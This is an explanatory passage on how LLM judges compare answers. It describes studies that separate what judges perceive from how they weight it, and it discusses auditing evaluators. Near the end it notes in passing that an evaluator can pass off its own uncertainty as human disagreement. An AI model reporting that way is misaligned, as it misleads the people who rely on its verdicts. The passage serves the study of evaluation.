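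### Separating what a judge sees from what it values

Two judges can agree that one answer is more detailed and the other clearer, and still disagree about which is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) separate noticing an attribute, which they call "perception", from deciding how much it counts, which they call "prioritization". They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes, one attribute at a time.

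Judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. Excluding two judges with strong position bias and any comparison that changed when the answers swapped places raised this average. Agreement was only 66% on whether the final answer was correct and 64% on factual accuracy, so when judges disagree about correctness, they often perceive the answers differently rather than value different things.

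Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's priorities by finding the attribute weights that best predicted its overall choices. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. They then kept the attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to labels from each dataset. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per dataset, refitting the weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested. Fine-tuning did better for three of them when it used all the labels.

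A developer could therefore make the attribute comparisons as steady as possible and let different groups of users set their own weights. But weights fitted to labels can also reward surface features. On RM-Bench, which is meant to test whether judges ignore style, several reweighted judges matched the labels almost perfectly because the labels could be predicted from the answers' style.

### Are these evaluators harder to audit?

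The main objection to evaluators that predict disagreement is that they are harder to check and compare. An auditor may need only one trusted label to check a verdict on a factual question, but needs many people's opinions to check a predicted 60–40 split. The measured share has a standard error of about 15 points with ten people, and about 5 points with 100. The right answer also depends on whose opinions count. An evaluator can also present its own uncertainty about the answer as human disagreement.

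Comparisons also depend on the measure used. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured one panel of 32 judges in several ways on three datasets. The panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels when measured by how closely its votes matched the split among humans, but 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by how varied its errors were. Against a single correct label per item, it was worth about two independent votes.

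Cao and colleagues' weights are easier to inspect than a verdict alone. They show, for instance, that Gemma-3-27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness. But the weights describe a judge's choices, not how it reaches them, and comparing one pair of answers on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls to the judge. A developer could also choose weights that make its own model win, so anyone running a public ranking would need to fix and publish the weights before seeing the results.
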